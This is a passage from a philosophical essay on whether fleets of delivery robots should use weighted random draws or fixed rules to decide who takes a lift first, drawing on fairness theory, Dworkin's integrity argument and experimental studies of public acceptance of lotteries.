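Suppose the resident is carrying heavy shopping and has a claim of 0.6, while the user has a claim of 0.4. The robot then gives way to the resident 60% of the time. If their claims were equal, it would give way 50% of the time.

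The hard part is putting numbers on claims, which Kirkpatrick and Eastwood raised as an objection to Broome's theory. Sharadin argues that this difficulty does not affect Broome's account of what fairness requires. Jain and colleagues add that every method of allocating scarce goods has to measure something uncertain, including methods that maximise total benefit. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the building's manager still has to work out how to compare heavy shopping with a cooling dinner.

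Weighted lotteries also give a chance to weak claims that arguably should have none. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines one patient who will die without a medicine and another who will only lose a finger. He argues that it would be very unfair if the second patient won the medicine in a weighted lottery. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which satisfies the strongest claims directly and draws lots only among people close to the cut-off. In their simulation, a quarter of the applicants could receive the good. Half of the places went to the strongest claims, and a lottery among the next strongest filled the other half. When most claims were of middling strength, the partial lottery reduced the expected benefit by only about 2%.

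A partial lottery suits service robots well. The robot could always give way to a resident who is ill and needs to get home quickly. It would draw lots only when neither side clearly has the stronger claim.

### Runs of losses

Jain and colleagues also measure the systemic exclusion rate, which is the proportion of people who receive a negative result from every decision-maker. In hiring, for example, companies that use the same software may all reject the same applicant. They cite a 2023 report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used one vendor, HireVue, for automated hiring. With randomisation, an applicant who loses at one company still has a chance at the next. In the simulation described above, the partial lottery cut the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

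The same measure applies to repeated encounters at a lift. If the draws are independent and a person loses each one with probability q, the chance of losing all m encounters is qᵐ. For a resident who meets the robot five times, this is 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. The table compares this with the two fixed rules and also gives the figures for a user whose deliveries meet a resident five times.

| Policy | Residents who lose all five times | Users who lose all five times |
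|---|---|---|
| Robot always goes first | 100% | 0% |
| Robot always gives way | 0% | 100% |
| Fresh draw, 52% chance of giving way | 2.5% | 3.8% |

A rule of always giving way spares residents any loss but moves all the losses to users. If there are as many users as residents, either fixed rule makes half of the people involved lose every time. With a random draw, only about 3% lose every time.

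The benefit depends on people having several encounters. Someone who meets the robot once has a 48% chance of losing, and someone who meets it twice has a 23% chance of losing both times. Over 30 encounters, a resident still has about a 32% chance of losing at least five times in a row. To rule out long streaks, the operator would have to recognise individual residents and remember their results, which many people would find more objectionable than the wait.

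If the robot always gives way, a resident who both uses the lift and orders deliveries wins when walking to the lift and loses when waiting for dinner. If everyone does both equally often, everyone wins half the time without a draw. The draw then mainly helps people who do one much more often than the other, such as a housebound resident who orders every meal but rarely leaves the flat, and whose deliveries would always have to wait under the fixed rule.

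Jain and colleagues worry that an early loss can weaken a person's position in later decisions. For example, poor access to treatment can damage someone's health, and a hospital may then rank them lower for the next treatment. This concern doesn't apply to the lift, because missing one ride doesn't make a resident more likely to miss another.

### Keeping the machine out of moral judgement

Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at the Saclay nuclear research centre in France, supports random choices because they remove the machine from ethical judgement, a reason unrelated to claims. In *Randomness*, an interview published by the French telecoms company Orange, he discusses self-driving cars that must "choose" whom to harm. He thinks no rule for such cases can be ethically flawless, whether it comes from a referendum or from a calculation of the best outcome. He argues that chance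 does not remove the harm, but that good and bad remain human concepts and the machine does not become a moral agent.

Grinbaum illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Joshua, who must find out which of his people has broken a divine ban. God refuses to name the culprit and tells Joshua to draw lots. The lot falls on Achan, who objects until Joshua reminds him that lots will also divide the promised land among the tribes. In Grinbaum's reading, Achan then confesses because he understands that the people's trust in the procedure is at stake.

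A draw may keep the robot from ranking the resident against the user, but people still decide which encounters go to a draw and what the odds are. Frédéric Serval, a data analysis manager who questions Grinbaum in the interview, makes a similar point when he says that calculations always serve goals chosen by a human developer. Equal odds would fit Grinbaum's view more easily than odds of 52%, which bring back some of the measurement he distrusts. He considers it very difficult or even impossible to put values into a numerical order.

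Grinbaum and the defenders of claims also disagree about how random the draw has to be. Serval observes that ordinary computers generate numbers by formula, so the numbers are only pseudo-random. The computer scientist Serge Abiteboul thinks the proposal requires true randomness, for example from a quantum device. Grinbaum answers that apparent randomness is enough, as long as users believe the choice is random.

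A draw that people reasonably believe is fair may be enough to preserve trust, but not to treat claims fairly. Henning imagines a coin that everyone reasonably believes to be fair until scientists discover, after the toss, that it was heavily biased. Many supporters of lotteries would say that the loser has a complaint because they never had a real chance. The same applies to a robot that seems to draw lots but always takes the lift from the same residents. A pseudo-random generator avoids this problem if its seed is unpredictable and unrelated to the people involved, so an operator doesn't need a quantum device to treat claims fairly.

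### Claims are not opinions

The arguments from Broome and from Jain and colleagues do not fully fit the lift example. They support giving chances to people who have a claim to a good, but the operator's proposal gives chances to opinions, and the people who hold those opinions may live in another city and never use this lift. Survey respondents don't lose a ride when the robot gives way, so they have no loss for a draw to compensate.

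The people at the lift may also not hold the views that the draw seems to assign to them. A resident may think robots should go first, and a user may think people should. If both hold opinions at random in the survey's proportions, they agree with each other in about half of all encounters. A robot with a 52% chance of giving way then acts against both their views in about 25% of encounters, compared with 23% under a fixed rule of always giving way. The draw therefore does not reduce such cases, and only asking the people present would.

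Survey shares are also a poor measure of how strong a claim is, because they show how many people favour an action but not how much stronger they think one claim is than the other. Suppose every respondent thinks the resident's claim is stronger by 51 to 49. All of them would say that the robot should give way, so if the odds were based on the survey, it would always give way. Under Broome's weighted lottery, the robot would go first in 49% of encounters.

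A person's opinion is more like a claim when it concerns their own interests. Piller describes children who can't agree on a Sunday outing, and whose parents might draw lots between their preferences. All the children will go on the outing and the parents owe each of them consideration, so giving a child's preference a chance also gives that child's claim a chance. A survey of one building could be similar if residents who walk to the lift want the robot to give way and those who rely on deliveries want it to go first. The odds would then reflect how many people have each interest, as in a lottery with one ticket per person, although everyone in the building would hold a ticket, not only the two people at the lift.

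The survey share could also set the odds if it is evidence about whose claim is stronger. Jain and colleagues propose a lottery for cases where predictive models trained on different samples of the same data give different answers about who should receive a good. People whom every model selects receive it directly. The rest enter the lottery, weighted by the proportion of models that selected them. In a test on Swiss unemployment data, one version randomised 32% of the places and lost only 0.2% in accuracy. If respondents are like these models, each making an uncertain judgement about the same claims, a 52% share could reasonably set the odds. But the models predicted a fact, whether someone would still be out of work after a year, while people in a contested choice disagree about values. The comparison therefore works only for someone who believes that one claim is correctly judged stronger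 and that respondents are trying to identify it.

People can also have a claim to influence over rules that govern them. The residents of a building share its lift and have to live with what the robot does there, so the manager arguably owes them a say. Whether the manager also owes them a draw depends, again, on what they have a claim to. If each resident has a claim to an equal vote, a majority vote satisfies it and no draw is owed. If each has a claim to an equal share of the outcomes, a draw or a system of turns satisfies it better. A respondent in another city has neither claim over this lift, but may have a claim to a say in a law or public standard for all such robots.

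When opinion is nearly tied, the two arguments lead to almost the same odds. The robot would have a 50% chance of giving way based on equal claims and a 52% chance based on the survey, a difference no resident could notice. When opinion is lopsided, the operator has to choose between the arguments. If 80% of respondents wanted the robot to give way but the resident and the user had equal claims, the user's delivery would go first in one encounter in five under a draw based on opinion, and in half of encounters under a draw based on claims.

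## The case for one rule on every robot

Whatever odds the operator chooses, a draw makes the robots treat people in identical situations differently. Suppose two neighbours in the lift example each meet the robot on the same evening. Both are empty-handed and in no great hurry, and the robot is carrying an ordinary dinner both times. It gives way to one and goes ahead of the other. If the second neighbour asks why, the manager can explain how the draw works but can't name any difference between the two neighbours.

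A manager can give residents a reason for a fixed rule. If the robots always go first, the manager can say that a customer is waiting upstairs and that the next lift will arrive in a minute. A resident who disagrees can reply that the lift is slower than the manager thinks, or that a neighbour's time matters more than a hot dinner, and can ask for a different rule. If the robot instead decides by drawing a random number, the resident can dispute only the odds. A fixed rule also lets residents know in advance what the robot will do.

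Supporters of the draw can answer that the robots did treat the neighbours alike, because each had a 52% chance of getting the lift. That answer works only if equal chances are enough to satisfy the principle of treating like cases alike.

### Treating like cases alike

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the principle of treating like people alike is empty. To apply it, we must first decide which people count as alike, which means deciding which people deserve the same treatment. The principle then amounts to the tautology that people who deserve the same treatment deserve the same treatment. So whether the robot wrongs a resident by making her wait for the lift depends on whether residents have a right to the lift, and not on whether her neighbour has to wait too.

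A stronger version of the principle avoids this problem. It holds that giving way to one neighbour is itself a reason for the robot to give way to the next. But this would make the first encounter binding on all the others, even if the robot had acted by mistake. It also favours uniformity without favouring either action. An operator could satisfy it by tossing a coin once, when the fleet starts work, and following the result for ever, which few supporters of a fixed rule would want.

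Defenders of a fixed rule therefore have to explain why someone who makes many decisions of the same kind should base them all on the same principle, because unequal results alone don't justify the rule.

### Dworkin's checkerboard laws

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offers such an explanation in *Law's Empire* (1986). *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) sets out the argument and criticises it. Suppose the public is evenly split on abortion. The legislature could give each side half of what it wants by forbidding abortion only to women born in even years. Dworkin uses the term "checkerboard" statutes for laws like this, which divide a moral question between the two sides by a feature that has nothing to do with it.

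Dworkin rejects these laws but concedes a great deal to them. He understands fairness as giving each group a roughly equal share of control over political decisions, and a checkerboard law does this well. He doesn't think justice rules it out either, since each side will see fewer injustices than if its opponents had won outright. He also doesn't object to luck as such. If we could rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners, he says, justice would hardly require us to leave them all behind just because only luck could decide whom we saved.

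He also considers whether we object because legislators would be voting for provisions they think unjust. He answers that we would still object if a computer produced the compromise from opinion polls and no legislator had to vote for it. A fleet that takes its odds from a survey works much like that computer.

Since neither fairness nor justice accounts for the objection, Dworkin concludes that another political value must explain it. He calls this value integrity. It requires a government to "speak with one voice", applying the principles it relies on for some people to everyone. A checkerboard law fails this requirement, even if it gets the proportions right, because the state has to endorse a principle to justify the abortions it allows and reject the same principle to justify the ones it forbids.

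A divided society can still compromise when every robot follows one rule. *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally* (Besson, 2003) develops Dworkin's distinction between external and internal compromise. People compromise externally when they settle which scheme to adopt, for example by accepting the result of a vote even if they think it mistaken. An internal compromise makes unprincipled exceptions within the scheme, as a law would if it allowed abortion only for women with blue eyes. An operator who chose external compromise would survey people and program every robot to follow the view with more support. The 48% would lose, but their answers would have counted as much as anyone else's.

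Dworkin's objection, applied to the fleet, is that the operator cannot defend all of its robots' decisions at once. It would have to justify the robots that give way by saying that a person's convenience comes before a machine's errand, and the robots that go first by saying that the customer's time counts as much as the resident's. Ten thousand human couriers would also decide differently from one another, but none of them would be responsible for all the decisions. The operator is responsible for all of its fleet's decisions, so it makes sense to ask which principle it accepts.

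A draw also produces a pattern of behaviour that hardly anyone would consider right in itself. Under a fixed rule of giving way, 52% of respondents see every robot do what they think it should, but none of them do under a draw. Besson makes a similar point about compromise. She attributes to the philosopher George Sher the view that people should compromise when thoughtful opponents cannot agree, because this shows respect and admits that they may be wrong. She replies that accepting the opponents' view after a fair vote shows at least as much respect, and that a halfway position may be one nobody believed in before the bargaining began.

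### What is wrong with a checkerboard

Westmoreland agrees that checkerboard laws are objectionable but thinks justice is enough to explain why. Dworkin's claim that justice permits them depends on the idea that the state should minimise the number of injustices. If the state held that view, a checkerboard law would apply it consistently, and integrity would give no grounds for complaint. But the view is hard to accept, since it would sometimes require the state to convict an innocent person to prevent a larger number of injustices. If people instead have rights that the state may not violate to reduce the total number of injustices, as Dworkin argues elsewhere, then justice already condemns checkerboard laws.

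The point about consistency helps an operator who wants to draw lots, because one principle can cover every encounter: each view on a contested choice should prevail in proportion to its support. The operator doesn't have to claim that giving way is right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Dworkin would answer that this principle is about sharing influence, which he has already granted, and that it still doesn't justify what any particular robot does. The main disagreement is over whether it has to. An operator that regards both actions as permissible can say that neither needs a stronger justification than a fair way of choosing between them.

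Another reply to Dworkin concerns the grounds for each decision. A law that denies a woman an abortion because of her birth year does so for a reason that has no bearing on whether she should have one. That is unjust to her however the law treats anyone else, and the inconsistency is only a sign of the injustice. A random number has no bearing on who should get the lift either, but the robot draws only between permissible actions. The resident who waits therefore loses nothing she had a right to and can't complain that the number is irrelevant. Residents who deny that the robot may go first would not accept this reply.

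### Convenience or principle

Besson thinks that when people's interests conflict but their principles do not, they may split the difference along almost any line that suits them. In an example she borrows from Dworkin, one person wants to play the trumpet while a neighbour wants to do algebra in the next apartment. They could agree on alternate evenings without either betraying a conviction. An arbitrary line can also be acceptable in allocating parking spaces between zones.

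Waiting a minute for a lift is more like the trumpet case than the abortion case. Dworkin supposes that people would prefer either uniform abortion law to the mixture, which means that some would rather lose completely than get half of what they want. Probably few of the 48% would feel this way about a lift, and most would be glad that the robots sometimes acted on their view.

But a dispute with low stakes can still be about principles. Besson's permission applies only when the parties don't disagree about the legitimacy or ethical importance of the interests involved, and she admits that interests and principles are often difficult to separate. The operator could learn more by asking respondents for their reasons. A draw divides a small burden if most of the 52% just don't want to wait, but it compromises a principle if most of them believe that a machine should never take precedence over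 a person.

Fixed assignment is the form of randomisation closest to a checkerboard law, because a resident's address decides which principle applies to her, just as a woman's birth year does in the abortion example. With a fresh draw for each decision, nobody is bound to lose every time. This lightens the burden, but the objection that the policy is incoherent still applies, since a law that decided each abortion by coin toss would hardly be more acceptable than one that went by year of birth.

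Dworkin's argument is also about governments, which claim to act for everyone and can force people to obey. A company that makes delivery robots does neither. The argument applies most clearly to a city that sets a standard for all the robots on its pavements, and less clearly to a private fleet. A building manager is somewhere between the two, since the residents did not elect the manager but can't easily avoid the lift.

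A draw does not end disagreement either. Besson points out that people who agree to compromise may still disagree about the terms, and some writers hold that any split other than fifty-fifty discriminates against one side. In the lift example, residents could argue about whether to hold a draw at all, and whether to use equal odds, the survey's 52% or one ticket per person affected. Under a fixed rule, they would have only the original disagreement about what the robot should do.

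### An arbitrary rule at every door

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman give the most direct reply to the complaint about arbitrariness in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects only in special circumstances. An employer who rejects an applicant for a silly reason may be choosing poorly, but the applicant can try elsewhere. Creel and Hellman are more concerned about many decision-makers using the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, because the same silly reason can then shut the same person out of a wide range of opportunities. This concern is behind the systemic exclusion rate.

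On this view, applying an arbitrary rule consistently makes matters worse. In the lift example, the survey is too close to show whether more people want the robots to give way or go first. If the operator tells residents that most people prefer the chosen rule, that may be false, and every robot would still follow the rule.

The reply fails against some fixed rules. A rule is not arbitrary if a good reason supports it, and those who want robots always to give way believe they have one. The harm is also much smaller than in hiring, since a resident who misses a lift has not lost a range of opportunities. The harm would grow if the same rule also governed doorways, narrow pavements and shop counters, because someone who walks slowly might have to wait for robots all day.

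Shared software can concentrate burdens in this way even when nobody intends it. A manufacturer that sets priorities for a whole fleet decides in advance who will bear the risk in every similar accident. The philosopher Patrick Lin gives the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car designed to minimise harm would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This may be defensible in a single crash, but as a policy for every car it penalises people for protecting themselves. Anyone who reviewed the crashes one at a time, such as a court hearing separate cases, could find each decision reasonable and never notice the pattern.

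A fleet of delivery robots could produce a milder version. Suppose the operator told the robots to minimise total delay, and they learned to go ahead of people who step back readily. Each decision would save a few seconds, but polite residents would do most of the waiting. A fresh random draw at each encounter, made regardless of the resident's behaviour, would spread the waits more evenly.

The company keeps this power under randomisation because it still chooses the odds. It could quietly give robots carrying orders from premium customers a 55% chance of going first instead of 48%, and no resident would be able to tell from a few encounters. A fixed rule that always favoured premium customers would be easier to notice and challenge, so in this respect one plain rule on every robot protects residents better than a draw whose odds they cannot see.

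### Judging one encounter or the whole fleet

Someone who objects to arbitrariness is thinking about a single encounter, whereas the case for proportional outcomes concerns the total across many encounters. Thoma uses her distinction between low-level and high-level agents to state what she calls the "moral proxy problem". An artificial agent that cannot bear moral responsibility acts as a proxy for a human, but it is often unclear which human. Whether we should frame the decision at the low level, as a single choice, or at the high level, as one policy for many choices, depends on who that human is.

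Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Accident 2 has the higher expected number of survivors, 1.5 against 1, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose Accident 1 to be sure of saving someone.

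A designer might instead have to choose one option for 100 such cases at once. Always going to Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The cautious option, which seemed reasonable in a single case, is therefore almost certain to save fewer people across all 100 cases.

Thoma gives a similar example of a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing one person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another vehicle. A driver might reasonably stay in lane to avoid any risk of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, and the chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

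The closer the options are, the more cases the designer needs. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%, so the expected number of survivors is 1.02. Over 100 rescues, the risky option would then do worse than the safe one about 46% of the time. That chance would fall to 0.5% only after roughly 33,500 rescues. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day reaches that number within four days, which is why the high-level view matters so much for robots.

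These examples concern attitudes to risk, not lotteries. Thoma mentions that tossing a fair coin seems fairer than letting one of two people suffer a harm for certain, but explicitly sets that issue aside. Applying her two framings to lotteries therefore extends her argument, and doing so does not automatically favour a lottery.

The rescue example favours a uniform policy if the designer cares only about the number of survivors. If the centre tossed a coin each time to decide which accident to attend, it would save 125 people on average, compared with 150 under the best uniform policy. The coin would raise the chance of survival from zero to 50% for each of the 100 people at the smaller accidents, but cut it from 50% to 25% for each of the 300 people at the larger ones.

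The lift case has the same structure, but much less is at stake. A random draw doesn't reduce the number of waits, and it satisfies slightly fewer opinions than the majority rule. Considering the whole fleet therefore gives the designer a reason to use a draw only if they already care about how satisfaction is divided.

It is also less clear who benefits from a proportional total. Lives saved add up across cases because each additional survivor gains something, whether or not anyone looks at the total. But a resident who waited in one of the 4,800 encounters where the robot did not give way gains nothing from the 5,200 where robots did, because the people who got the lift were strangers in other buildings.

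Supporters of the draw can reply that if she meets the robot often, she will get the lift on other days. They can add that if she favours the minority view, she may value living with machines that give it some weight. The first benefit depends on her own encounters with the robot, so the fleet's total is irrelevant to it. The second will satisfy only people who care about the influence of their opinions, and a tired resident has no obligation to care.

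But a fixed rule based on a survey has a similar weakness. "Most people prefer it this way" is also a statement about a total, and it is an even worse answer to someone who will lose every time. The operator can answer her without referring to other people's opinions or other people's lifts only if the rule has a reason that applies to the encounter itself, such as that people come before machines. The objection from arbitrariness is therefore a much stronger argument for a rule the operator can defend on its merits than for one that merely follows a 52% majority.

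The choice of framing also affects the survey. Thoma points out that the Moral Machine website assumed the low-level view, because it asked what one car should do in one accident. She suggests that researchers could instead ask for people's considered judgement about many cases together. The survey in the lift example also asks about a single encounter between a robot and a resident, but the operator uses the answers to decide what 10,000 robots should do every day. If the question were about the fleet, some of the 52% might accept a mixture and others might insist on one rule.

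The two framings sometimes lead to the same answer. Thoma discusses an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that drivers who could choose their own cars' ethical settings might all choose selfish ones, even though everyone would prefer all the cars to have more considerate settings. Each driver then has a reason to accept a common setting. Residents who also order deliveries could be in this position if every user told the robot to go first. This is a good argument against leaving the choice to users, but it doesn't show whether a fixed rule is better than a random draw, because the operator could impose the same odds on everyone.

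### Sharing responsibility for the result

Many writers hold that designers and users share responsibility for what an artificial agent does. Thoma argues that sharing it becomes difficult when users, judging a single decision, would choose a different design from designers, who judge the total across all decisions. If cautious cars cause more deaths overall because they follow the judgement of individual drivers, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the total. If the designers instead choose the option with the best total, it seems unfair to blame a user whose car took a gamble she would have refused. Anyone held responsible for a decision has some claim to have it judged from their own position, and the designer cannot satisfy everyone's claim.

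Both framings have drawbacks, in her view. The low-level framing respects reasonable disagreement by leaving decisions to individuals, but it can produce a worse overall outcome. The high-level framing gives companies or governments control over decisions people used to make for themselves. It can also leave users feeling responsible for acts they did not choose, since they decide whether to use the machine and often see what it does.

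A draw at the lift divides people in the same way. The company can point to its daily totals, but the user upstairs has ordered one dinner and the manager has one lift. If the robot takes the lift ahead of a neighbour, the user may have to face that neighbour the next morning, and citing "52% across the fleet" would be a poor apology. Legal liability is a separate matter, but it would be morally unfair to make the user defend a result that makes sense only across the fleet. If the company uses the total to justify the draw, it should be the one to explain it to the person who had to wait.

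## What surveys and experiments show about acceptance of random decisions

An operator that draws lots has to justify the result to the residents who lose, so it needs to know how many people accept random decisions. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied this with accidents and medical shortages, in which someone dies or goes without treatment. Few respondents wanted a machine to choose victims by sex or social status. Support for drawing lots varied much more, from 3% to 67% of answers, and depended heavily on the other options offered.

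### Ignoring personal traits

Visitors to the Moral Machine had no direct way to say that a car should ignore the victims' sex. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of offering that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. About half the respondents had to choose which group a self-driving car should save. Given men and women, 87.7% chose the women. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did.

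The wording probably increased support for treating people equally. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, defending the Moral Machine, which they ran, point out that the word "kill" appears in the first two answers but not in "treat equally". The same policy sounds much worse when described as a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a survey of 843 Americans, in which the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support was still 92.6% for ignoring gender and 84.7% for ignoring status. But as Awad and colleagues note, on half of the questions it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the original survey. Some of that drop may come from the different sample.

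Awad and colleagues also report how 585,531 Moral Machine users set a slider for each trait, where the midpoint meant that the trait should make no difference. Most users did not want status or gender to matter much, but they still favoured saving younger people over older ones. The two research teams therefore agree about gender and status but not about age. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where the user set it.

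Bigman and Gray never offered a random draw, so none of this is evidence for drawing lots. A car that ignores gender still needs a rule for deciding whom to hit. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish impartiality from the decision rule. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they call a decision impartial if a certain kind of consideration, here the victims' personal characteristics, has no influence on it. Several rules are impartial in this sense. The car could draw lots, alternate between the two outcomes, stay on course or always swerve left.

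Suppose a car is heading towards a woman and could swerve into a man instead. If it always stays on course, the woman dies. This rule is impartial, since her sex plays no part in the decision, but it gives her no chance of surviving. A random draw is also impartial, and it gives both people the same chance.

This distinction changes the meaning of Robohub's motorcyclist poll, in which only one of the two riders wore a helmet. The Open Roboethics initiative added the 45% who chose braking to the 3% who chose a random number generator and concluded that almost half of the participants favoured random chance. But braking and doing nothing else is a form of inaction, and another 30% said the car shouldn't be able to detect helmets. So 78% chose an option that doesn't depend on who wears a helmet, but only 3% chose a random draw. The respondents were readers who chose to take part, and Robohub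 doesn't say how many there were, so the percentages can't be taken as a measure of public opinion.

### Inaction as a rival to the draw

Paulo and colleagues compared three impartial rules in an online study with 102 participants. In the scenarios, a self-driving car with faulty brakes had to kill either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Participants saw each pair three times. They could always choose which person the car should kill, or pick a third option that changed each time: choosing randomly, alternating between the two kinds of victim, or taking no action.

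Participants chose inaction in 76.1% of the cases that offered it, random choice in 67.0% and alternation in 61.1%. Inaction was significantly more popular than the other two. Choices varied even more with who the two victims were. Across the three rules, participants chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time for a man and a woman, 73.5% for a doctor and a homeless person, and 41.2% for a child and an elderly person.

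Participants never had to choose among the three rules, so someone who would accept any of them to avoid choosing between a man and a woman counted as a supporter of all three. The 67.0% therefore shows that most participants preferred a random choice of victim to one based on personal traits, but it does not show that they preferred a random choice to inaction. In Robohub's poll, which offered both, inaction was 15 times as popular as a random choice.

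Paulo and colleagues use the same reasoning to reinterpret a 2021 study by De Freitas and Cikara, which found that people were less outraged by cars that kill at random than by cars that deliberately kill members of a particular group. De Freitas and Cikara took this as a preference for randomness, but Paulo and colleagues think people were responding to the random car's impartiality. Their own results fit that explanation, since inaction involves no chance and was more popular than the draw.

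The appeal of inaction may not extend to the lift example. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people like the rule of staying on course because it avoids a deliberate decision to kill someone. A delivery robot that stands still outside an open lift lets the resident have the ride, and if it does so every time, it is following a fixed rule of giving way. In the Open Roboethics initiative's lift pilot, respondents ranked doing nothing as the least appropriate behaviour for a robot with urgent mail.

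Alternation may also do better at a lift than it did in this study, because a resident who waits today can have the next turn.

### When one option does less harm

Bodenschatz and colleagues offered people a random draw alongside an option that clearly harmed fewer people. Students at a German university earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. The researchers then formed groups of four and made one member the decider. This person could cancel one member's earnings, cancel the earnings of the other two, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal odds. Fifty deciders chose with real money at stake for 150 other participants. Another 52 chose hypothetically, knowing that everyone would keep their pay.

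When real money was at stake, 48% of deciders cancelled one person's earnings and 46% used the draw. In the hypothetical version, 55.8% cancelled one person's earnings and 34.6% used the draw. The real-money deciders who used the draw therefore accepted an average of 1.5 losers when they could have had one.

The researchers conclude that drawing lots is especially attractive when the consequences are real. But the two percentages being compared, 34.6% and 46%, each come from only about 50 people, which is too few to establish this. Even if real money made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

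The instructions said that deciders would learn the result either way, so drawing lots would not have kept them from knowing whom they had hurt. They might also have wanted to avoid making the decision. To test this, the researchers asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. Half gave the most points to the decider who drew lots, and 45.8% gave the most to the one who cancelled a single person's earnings. The average scores for these two deciders were almost equal, at 45.1 and 43.6.

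The ratings show that many people find a draw morally respectable. Bodenschatz and colleagues infer that moral considerations led deciders to draw lots, but the raters were judging other people's choices. We can't tell from their ratings whether the deciders had moral reasons or were glad to leave the choice to a computer.

The third study used life-and-death cases and an online sample in the United States. In one case, an empty self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two. Of 389 respondents, 67.6% wanted it to kill the one and 30.6% wanted a draw with equal odds. A separate group of 372 read about software that had to send the only available specialist to one of two Covid-19 patients. One was 50 years old with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. In this group, 51.1% chose the draw. These figures exclude about three in ten of the original respondents,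 who failed attention checks.

The lift example is more like the hospital case, because neither option is clearly better. That is a reason to expect more support for a draw there than in the car case. But the hospital scenario also described the patients and appeared during the pandemic, so the lack of a best answer may not fully explain why support differed between the hospital and car cases.

### Equal reasons, but no coin

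Many people reject a draw even when they can't find a better reason for either side. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, showed this in ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, a hospital had one intensive care place for two people hurt in a car crash, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 who had caused it. When 61 students compared the reasons for saving each patient, 59% found them equally strong. Another 58 students had to say what the hospital should do, and only 17% chose to toss a coin.

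The gap remained when participants were asked which choice would be fairest, with 36% picking the coin even though 76% of a comparison group thought the arguments for the two patients were equally fair. Reducing the harm to the loser did not raise support for the coin. In a version where the hospital had two intensive care places, and the patient in the older one still had a 40% chance of survival, 29% supported the coin, compared with 31% in the original version.

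When the description stressed that the two doctors held firmly to opposite views, 48% accepted a coin toss, compared with 23% when it did not. This version is closest to a contested choice, because two people disagree and neither will persuade the other.

Lower stakes also seem to make people more willing to toss a coin. In another experiment, two friends couldn't decide between a play and a concert, and 52% of students would have tossed a coin, slightly more than the 42% in a comparison group who thought the reasons were equally good. When two researchers disagreed about whose name should come first on an article, 30% chose the coin. But Keren and Teigen also describe a real case in which a Michigan judge flipped a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. The state's supreme court publicly reprimanded him. People expect reasons from a judge even when the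 decision is small, and residents may expect them from a building manager too.

Acceptance depended heavily on how the researchers described the draw. With the two crash victims, 30% of students agreed to "toss a coin", 67% to "use a random device" and 78% to "give an equal chance" to each victim. Each group had only about 40 students, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. When students compared four ways of making a random choice, including a nurse drawing a name, they ranked the coin first most often, so they did not consider coins less fair than other random methods. Keren and Teigen suggest that people like the abstract aim of equal chances but focus on the drawbacks when they picture someone carrying it out.

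An operator could therefore get almost any level of support by choosing its words. Many residents would probably say yes if a survey asked, "Should both people have an equal chance?" The survey should instead describe what residents will experience when a robot generates a number and takes the lift ahead of them.

Suspicion of bias is another reason to accept a draw. In the last experiment, a doctor had to give a kidney to one of two patients. Students rated the acceptability of a coin toss at 3.7 out of 10 on average. When the doctor was distantly related to one of them, the rating rose to 5.5. A delivery company also has an interest in the result, since its customers pay for fast deliveries. Residents who expect it to favour its customers may prefer a draw to the company's judgement, provided they trust the draw.

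### Why people choose the coin

Someone who chooses a draw may think the two options are equally good, or may have a preference but not want to act on it. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Indecision Modeling* by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. One group of 62 people each answered 15 such questions and could choose to flip a coin. They did so in 275 of 930 answers (about 30%). A second group of 60 had to choose a patient every time.

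If people chose the coin only when they had no preference, they would split evenly between the patients when they had to choose. Dividing the first group's coin answers equally would give the less popular patient 23% of the votes, but that patient received only 17% in the second group. Assuming the two groups had similar views, roughly seven in ten of the people who chose the coin would have chosen the more popular patient without that option.

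In an example from McElfresh and colleagues' studies, two patients need a kidney, and one has three alcoholic drinks a week while the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most flipped a coin when they had that option. They evidently noticed the difference but did not think it should decide who got the kidney.

In a larger study, 132 people each made 40 decisions with the option of flipping a coin, and 26 of them never used it. The researchers tested several mathematical models of the other 106 people's choices. In one model, people flip a coin when the patients seem about equally deserving, and in another, when both seem very deserving. No single model fitted everyone best. The researchers suggest that people often use a random method to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps responsibility for it. Bodenschatz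 and colleagues had concluded that avoidance was not the main reason in their experiment. Both motives probably play a part, but neither team asked people directly why they had chosen the draw.

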